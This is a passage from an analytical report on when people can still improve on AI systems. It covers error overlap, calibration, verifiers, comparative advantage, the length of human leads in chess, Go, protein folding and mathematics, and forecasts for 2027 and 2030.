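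Their data still support the broader point that pairs gain less when the partners share more errors. They paired 145 people with 20 AI models to sort images into 16 categories, and put the threshold for this task at about 0.2. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

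### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

Even a person with useful knowledge may combine it badly with the AI's. Suppose a doctor and a program have seen the same blood test. If the doctor treats the program's agreement as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the test twice. Amin and colleagues, whose rare-disease example appears above, model this mistake to find out when an AI is good enough to help a person and when it is good enough to replace one.

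In their model, the task is to estimate a number from a pool of equally informative clues. The person and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats all its clues as new. Write τ₀ for the strength of the background knowledge that everyone has, and τ_H and τ_A for the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence. The expected squared error of the person working with the AI is then

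1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. Comparing these with the team's error gives the range in which the team does best. The table shows this comparison when the background knowledge is as strong as the person's evidence, with AI strength given as a multiple of the person's.

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | AI starts to help the person at | AI does better alone above |
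|---|---|---|
| 25% | any strength | 2.56 |
| 50% | any strength | 1.41 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 75% or more | never usefully | 1.00 |

When the overlap is two-thirds, an AI with half the person's evidence makes the person perform worse, while an AI with equal evidence helps. An AI with 1.2 times the person's evidence does better alone. When the overlap is low, the person can still help a considerably stronger AI.

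Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays about the same when the AI takes in more clues from the same sources. The AI can therefore improve until it passes the right-hand threshold, even though the person still has evidence the AI lacks. This upper limit exists only because the person doesn't allow for the overlap correctly. Someone who did would improve on the AI however strong it was, as long as they had some evidence of their own. But they would need to know how much of the AI's evidence they shared, which is hard to find out from a recommendation on a screen.

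### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that it isn't safe to go with whichever partner is more confident, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that exactly 80 per cent of the cases to which a partner gives an 80 per cent chance of "yes" turn out to be "yes".

Here is an example with 100 cases.

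| Cases | Person's chance of "yes" | AI's chance of "yes" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | All "yes" |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | All "no" |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | All "no" |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 "yes", 25 "no" |

Both partners are calibrated. Each gives an 80 per cent chance of "yes" to 50 cases, of which 40 are "yes", and a 30 per cent chance to the other 50, of which 15 are "yes". Alone, each gets 75 of the 100 cases right. When they disagree, the partner who says 80 per cent is more confident, because 80 is further from 50 than 30 is, but that partner is always wrong. A team that follows the more confident partner therefore gets only 65 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55 per cent in those cases, so the team still answers "yes" and again gets 65 right.

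The opposite rule, siding with the less confident partner, would get 85 right here but fail on other sets of cases. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or no. If the rule never does worse than the less accurate partner on any set of cases, it must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough, because a calibrated partner who is that sure is right 95 per cent of the time overall but may be right much less often when the other disagrees.

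The theorem means that calibration alone can't guarantee a team's success, not that teams usually fail. The partners also need independent errors or, more realistically, records of who turned out to be right when they disagreed. A hospital that kept such records could learn in which kinds of cases its doctors should overrule the AI. Peng and colleagues also suggest letting one partner decide and having the other step in only to correct obvious errors, as in Meehl's example.

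### Searching with a verifier

A verifier is a cheap and reliable test of whether a proposed answer is correct. With a perfect one, nobody has to decide which partner to believe. If the AI solves a problem with probability p and the person independently solves it with probability q, at least one of them solves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The combined chance of success can never be less than p, the AI's chance alone. If the AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the person 10 per cent, together they succeed 64 per cent of the time. The person's failures waste only time and money. This is why a small search like Robert Gerbicz's could improve a mathematical record even if he was not the better searcher overall.

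The money could also have bought more AI attempts. If a second attempt were independent of the first, it would raise the AI's chance of success from 60 to 84 per cent, far more than the person would. But problems differ in difficulty, so an AI that fails on a problem once is more likely to fail on it again. The formula for independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the average success rate and n is the number of attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this formula can overstate the share of problems solved but never understate it. However many attempts the AI makes, that share can't exceed the proportion of problems it has some chance of solving.

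Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined records of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly weak model, on 128 mathematics problems. Its success rate averaged 27 per cent per attempt. If that rate applied to every problem, the model would be expected to solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten independent attempts. Its actual rates on the individual problems give 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Another model, Gemma-7B, struggled with many of the same problems. Iyengar proves that replacing a few of many attempts by one model with attempts by another helps only if the second model does better on the problems the first still fails, which can't be determined from its average score on all the problems.

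Suppose an AI attempt costs $10 and a person's attempt costs $1,000. Of 100 problems, there are 60 that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of solving on each attempt and 40 that it cannot solve. The person has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem.

1. Ten AI attempts per problem cost $10,000 in total and solve nearly all of the 60.
2. Another 100 AI attempts on each of the remaining 40 problems would cost $40,000 and solve none.
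3. Paying the person to try those 40 would also cost $40,000 and solve about four.

The person is worth hiring here, but only for the problems the AI has already failed on. This assumes the AI has no chance of solving those problems. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance, another 100 attempts would solve about 25 of the 40. The person and the extra attempts are equally good value when the AI's chance per attempt is about one in 950. After ten failures, nobody can tell a chance of one in 950 from zero, so a buyer may have to pay for many more attempts to find out whether the person is worth the money.

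METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, made a real comparison of costs using a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that METR put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR calls this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' hours went into ideas that failed, and the estimate includes them. METR then let six AI models, working separately, spend up to $10,000 on improving a record from March 2026. That would buy about a 4 per cent gain at the human price, but the models made only small contributions. For many other tasks nobody has good figures. The well-known graphs of how long a task AI agents can complete leave out the cost of the work, as Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

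### When the verifier makes mistakes

A weak partner can again do harm if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a set of software tests accepts every correct program and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, and the team submits a random program from those that pass. An AI that writes a correct program 90 per cent of the time succeeds at that rate alone. Adding one program from a partner who is right 10 per cent of the time lowers the rate to about 87 per cent, because the team sometimes submits an incorrect program from the partner instead of a correct one from the AI.

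More attempts can't fully make up for a poor test either. Iyengar gives the limit for repeated attempts by one solver on one problem. If the solver is right with probability p, and the test accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

With these tests, a solver that is right 10 per cent of the time has a limit of about 53 per cent, however many attempts it makes. If the tests accepted only 1 per cent of incorrect programs, the limit would be about 92 per cent. A person who improved the tests could therefore help more than one who wrote another program.

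A team with no way to test answers might submit the one the AI gives most often. More attempts then help on problems where the most common answer is right, but make failure more certain on the rest. A partner who could recognise the right answer among the AI's attempts would be useful even if they could never have produced it themselves.

### Comparative advantage

People can also be useful even when they find nothing the AI misses. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo, someone who is worse at every task can still add to total output when the better worker's time is limited.

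Suppose an hour of computing lets an AI write 100 reports or 50 translations, while a person can write one report or one translation in an hour, all of the same quality. If customers want both, the person should translate, because each translation the person does frees enough computing for the AI to write two more reports, whereas the person could have written only one in that hour.

The person in this example adds to the amount of work done without making any of it better. They correct no errors and solve nothing that the AI could not, so error correlation is irrelevant. The benefit disappears if there is enough computing for the AI to do everything anyone wants.

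In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computing can do all valuable work. He concludes that AI eventually does everything essential to growth, while some less essential work may be left to people. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that such AI "revalues" human skills rather than making them obsolete. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work. In the translation example, a person's hour replaces a fiftieth of an hour of computing. If an hour of computing is worth $50, the person's hour is worth $1.

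*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, argues that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very different from earlier technology. One such assumption is that dividing up the work takes no time or effort. The person's translation saves the AI 72 seconds of computing, so if the AI needs longer than that to explain the job and check the result, it would do better to translate the text itself.

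## How long human contributions are likely to last

Twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still improve on chess engines' recommendations. At AtCoder's heuristic final, people went from first place to well behind an AI in 12 months. The interval varies just as much in other fields, and several human leads have not ended yet, so a typical length is hard to estimate.

### Intervals by field

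Each interval in the table runs from when an AI first performed about as well as the best people to the last documented human win or useful addition.

| Field | AI first matched the best people | Last human win or useful addition | Interval | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with days per move | 1997, Deep Blue | 2017, Edwards's prepared move | 20 years | Probably |
| Chess fortresses | 1997, Deep Blue | 2023, a study that Stockfish 16 still failed | 26 years | For that study |
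| Go, using an exploit | 2016, AlphaGo | 2023, Pelrine's wins by hand | 7 years | No |
| Two-player poker | January 2017, Libratus | None since | None | Not retested |
| Dota 2 | April 2019, OpenAI Five | April 2019, 42 wins by the public | Days | Not retested |
| Protein structures | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 2024, expert groups lead on complexes | 4 years | Unclear |
| AtCoder heuristic final | July 2025, OpenAI's model comes second | July 2025, Dębiak's win | Under a year | Yes |
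| Sum-difference exponent | May 2025, AlphaEvolve | 2025, Zheng's bound | Months | No |
| Kissing numbers | May 2025, AlphaEvolve | 2026, Takhanov and Yun | Over a year | No |
| Proofs of open problems | May 2026, unit distance problem | October 2026, a simpler 3SUM proof | 5 months | No |

Some of these dates are debatable. Deep Blue won only one short match, so the chess intervals could instead start from Kramnik's defeat in 2006, which would shorten both by nine years. At AtCoder, both dates come from the same contest, so the interval is an upper limit. Excluding the exploit would shorten the Go interval to days, because the latest well-documented win on even terms is Lee Sedol's fourth game against AlphaGo.

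The table has no row for medicine because researchers have not tested successive AI systems on the same cases. It also omits AI research because the evidence that AI has matched the best researchers is still mixed.

### Why the average misleads

The ten intervals average about six years, but half are about a year or less. Without the two chess rows, the average falls below two years.

The cases that are still open pull the average down. An AI solved the unit distance problem in May 2026, so the interval for proofs could not yet be longer than seven months, however long mathematicians go on contributing. Leaving out the open cases would make the bias worse. Suppose that human contributions last one year in half of all fields and ten years in the other half, and that AI matched the best people in all of them two years ago. Only the one-year cases have ended, so leaving out the open cases gives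 an average of one year. Counting the open cases at their present length of two years gives 1.5 years, which is still well below the true average of 5.5.

The periods for poker and Dota 2 may also look too short, since hardly anyone has had a chance to play the programs again. But the table is also biased in the other direction, because it is less likely to include fields where people never won again after an AI passed them, since there was no win to report.

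Recent fields could not have produced a 20-year interval, so the table can't prove that intervals are getting shorter. There is reason to expect it, though, because a person is most useful while the AI is only slightly better, and fast progress shortens that period. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who shares half of the AI's evidence can improve on the AI until its evidence is 1.41 times as strong as the person's. Getting from equality to that point takes five years if the AI's evidence doubles in strength every ten years, and six months if it doubles every year.

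Margondai and colleagues found that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65 per cent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39 per cent. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. These findings measure how quickly AI catches up, not how long people remain useful afterwards, but AI that catches up in a year probably won't stay close to human level for long.

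### Reasons to expect more human wins

Anyone looking for a weakness in a released program can study a version that no longer changes. An attacker needs only one exploit, so the developers have to prevent them all. In the Go experiments, the repairs for one exploit did not stop the next.

Some fields also lack a quick test of success. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the theoretical physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to a training method in which models practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models trained this way can improve without human examples, but a computer cannot easily check whether a research question was worth asking. Tilloy thinks that in about August 2026 public models became stronger than most of his colleagues at most technical tasks. He still finds them worse than the best researchers at thinking of good questions and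 getting out of dead ends.

Lack of data matters too. On the protein test Zheng describes, the agents' accuracy dropped sharply when they could not use databases of known sequences and structures.

People can also know things that the AI has had no chance to learn. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians get to know a new kind of object by playing with examples of it, often for months. He said a model could read a paper about the object, but absorbing the idea would require training a new model, which is very expensive.

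Litt also pointed out that the leading models tended to solve the same problems, whereas each problem in the benchmarks had been solved by at least one person. When a computer can check the answers, a weaker solver who succeeds on different problems is still useful. But Litt was speaking before the AI proofs of 2026, and newer models may overlap less in the problems they solve.

Another human advantage was endurance. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. That result is from an early 2025 report, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

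Lists of what AI can't do go out of date quickly. In July 2026, the same review listed ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize, as one of the more durable human advantages. The leading systems had scored under 5 per cent on it in 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Reasons to expect fewer

AI can also attack AI systems and improve on their results. A program found the ring exploit in Go, and AI agents exceeded 600 spheres in dimension 11 before Ganzhinov did. Developers can run such searches before they release a system and fix the weaknesses they find. The makers of Libratus did something similar each night of the poker match.

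As the AI improves, the person also has less to correct. In the earlier example with independent errors, the person was right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, and when they disagreed, the person was right 17 per cent of the time. Halving the AI's errors lowers this last figure to 9 per cent, and halving them again lowers it to 5 per cent.

People are also slow and expensive. When Litt bet in 2025 on whether AI would write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, the terms capped the cost at about $100,000 a paper, roughly what a mathematician's paper costs to produce. In September 2026 he wrote that existing systems could produce "relatively high quality results" for a few dollars. Those results may not meet the journal's standard, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. But at a few dollars an attempt, a buyer can afford thousands of AI attempts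 before paying a mathematician.

Human contributions could also end because fewer people learn the necessary skills. Supervisors have traditionally given graduate students fairly easy open problems to practise on, and AI can now solve many of these, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. This would happen slowly, since today's experts have decades of work ahead of them.

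### What mathematicians expect

Litt's forecasts show how fast a careful observer's expectations can change. In March 2025 he gave AI a 25 per cent chance of being able to write *Annals*-level papers in number theory on its own by 2030, and bet against it at three to one. He conceded the bet in August 2026, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. No AI had yet met its terms, but he expected one to very soon.

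Litt explained his mistake in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He had noticed that models lacked many of the skills mathematicians use, and assumed they would need those skills. The models acquired some easily and didn't need others, because they were so much better than people in other ways. He still thought the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

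His forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, went wrong even faster. In the Epoch AI interview, he predicted that AI would solve none of them autonomously in the next ten years, and gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15 per cent chance of being proved by anyone in that time. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the proof about a year later, on 20 November 2026, after working with Claude. Whether AI solved the problem autonomously depends on how much of the work was Alpöge's.

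Early in 2026, Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that in five years he expected to be doing the best work of his life with AI tools. By September he was more cautious about relying on what AI does badly. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, names theory-building, asking questions and explaining results as areas where people are arguably still ahead. He advises universities not to reorganise around these areas, because models improve faster than universities change. He still expects a greater need for mathematicians, but to understand the new results rather than to find what AI missed.

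Two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disagreed at a congress in July about how long human contributions will last. Jacob Tsimerman was confident that AI would "very shortly" be better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do. He noted that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Yu Deng expected mathematicians to keep supplying theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details, though he expected more and more of the work to count as technical. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence so far was consistent with either outcome. Several results since then have favoured Tsimerman's view, but they are mostly solutions to stated problems, which Deng was prepared to leave to AI.

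In *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, August 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak gives different reasons for people to stay in mathematics, which don't require them to be better than AI at anything. He warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems or build theories will be disappointed. He expects people to remain because their curiosity has often led to useful discoveries, and because society needs people who understand the results. He thinks they can keep up by using more powerful abstractions, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics.

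Matt Baker, another mathematician, expects people to matter to research "for a while, at least", but increasingly as curators of knowledge. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, he reports having dozens of problems that public models can't solve, and says he could easily think of harder ones. Citing a theorem of Kurt Gödel, he adds that there will always be problems that even the best AI can't solve. This gives mathematicians little reassurance, because people may not be able to solve those problems either.

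### A brief centaur period

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks mathematics entered its centaur period in 2026. His *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, 2026) compares AI to a good PhD student who knows a great deal but still needs direction, encouragement and checking. The period would end when people could solve almost no problems that AI couldn't. He says chess had only a short centaur "moment". By the table's dates it lasted about 20 years, though centaurs clearly led in tournaments for a much shorter time.

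Tilloy also expects the period to be short in physics. He argues that the AI companies' unreleased models are already a generation ahead of the public ones, and that growing computing power should allow about two more generations without any new ideas. This is a good reason to expect better models, but a weaker reason to expect them to have good taste in research questions, which is harder to train because a computer can't score it.

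Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes the opposite view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a lasting "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. He makes an exception for some future break in the trend, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

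### How soon AI might overtake researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects such a break soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

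Their main evidence is a METR estimate, which implies that AI is already making one company progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the estimate is rough. METR put the total speed-up at about two and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

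Members of the group have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as their AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The speed-up in late 2026 then surprised them.

Other forecasters expect this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

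Even a superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily end human contributions. By definition, it would do better alone than people do alone, but a person might still be able to improve its work. Chess engines surpassed human players years before centaurs (teams of a person and an engine) lost their lead over engines alone.

### Forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own judgements from early December 2026, not those of the forecasters above. Each is the chance that at least one such case occurs during the year, so it can be high even if people lose nearly every time.

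| Kind of contribution | Event | During 2027 | During 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating the system in play | A person beats a current top Go program by hand | 65% | 35% |
| Giving a better answer | An unaided person improves a mathematical bound held by an AI | 85% | 45% |
| Giving a better answer | A human group finishes ahead of every server on protein complexes at CASP | 60% (2028) | 45% |
| Correcting an AI error | People with a strong, recent AI beat that AI alone in an experiment | 70% | 40% |
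| Redirecting the work | A person's instruction gets a stuck AI to a new research result | 90% | 55% |

The Go forecast requires an even game on a full-sized board against the leading program, which must use a network released in the previous 12 months and at least 1,000 visits a move. The player may prepare with a computer but not use one during the game, and the game record must be public. The figure is high mainly because Wu has said the ring problem is "still unsolved". It isn't higher mainly because there is a chance that nobody will try. If researchers trained a new adversary against KataGo's transformer networks and it failed, the 2027 figure should drop to about 30 per cent. The chance that a professional will win an even match without an exploit in 2027 is about 2 per cent.

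A new mathematical bound counts if a person publishes a better value than the AI's, another person or a checking program confirms it, and no AI model supplied ideas or code. Ordinary optimisation software is allowed. AI systems now hold many records that few people have tried to beat, and Takhanov and Yun improved seven in one paper. The condition most likely to fail is the one excluding AI help, since more mathematicians will work with AI as Kamenetsky did. If no unaided person improves such a bound in the first half of 2027, the forecast for 2030 should fall by half.

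Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the latest CASP had just been held in Rome, so the next is due in 2028. The forecast comes true if an entry registered as a human group beats every server in the assessors' main ranking for complexes. Human groups have an advantage because they get more time, but many will just use it to run AI for longer. There is only about a 15 per cent chance that the assessors will attribute the win to experts' decisions on individual proteins.

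Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company has disbanded the group, so a new specialised program from DeepMind looks less likely. General-purpose models could become competitors instead. They have beaten the best automatic methods of the early CASP contests under similar conditions, but Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that they rely on memory, which would help less with unpublished structures. The full comparison of human groups and servers from the 2026 contest could change this forecast a lot in either direction.

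A result counts as a correction only if it comes from a published experiment with at least 1,000 decisions and an AI released no more than 18 months earlier. The AI alone must beat people alone, and people using the AI must beat both by more than chance would explain. Few experiments test the AI by itself, which lowers the figure. It would fall further if several large trials with current models found that people made the AI's results worse.

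To demonstrate redirection, researchers must publish a new result on an open problem with a log that shows the AI failing repeatedly, a person giving an instruction, and the successful approach following from it. The Grothendieck work would have qualified in 2026. A log can't show that the AI would have stayed stuck without the instruction, so a better test would run the same system with and without expert direction on at least 20 open problems, at equal total cost. If someone runs this test in 2027, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the directed runs will solve more problems.

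All the forecasts for 2030 are based on a 45 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the start of that year. For redirection, the chance of a qualifying case is about 15 per cent if that happens and 85 per cent if it doesn't. The combined chance is roughly 55 per cent. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would lower every figure in the 2030 column. A deliberate slowdown, or evidence that METR had overestimated the speed-up, would raise them.
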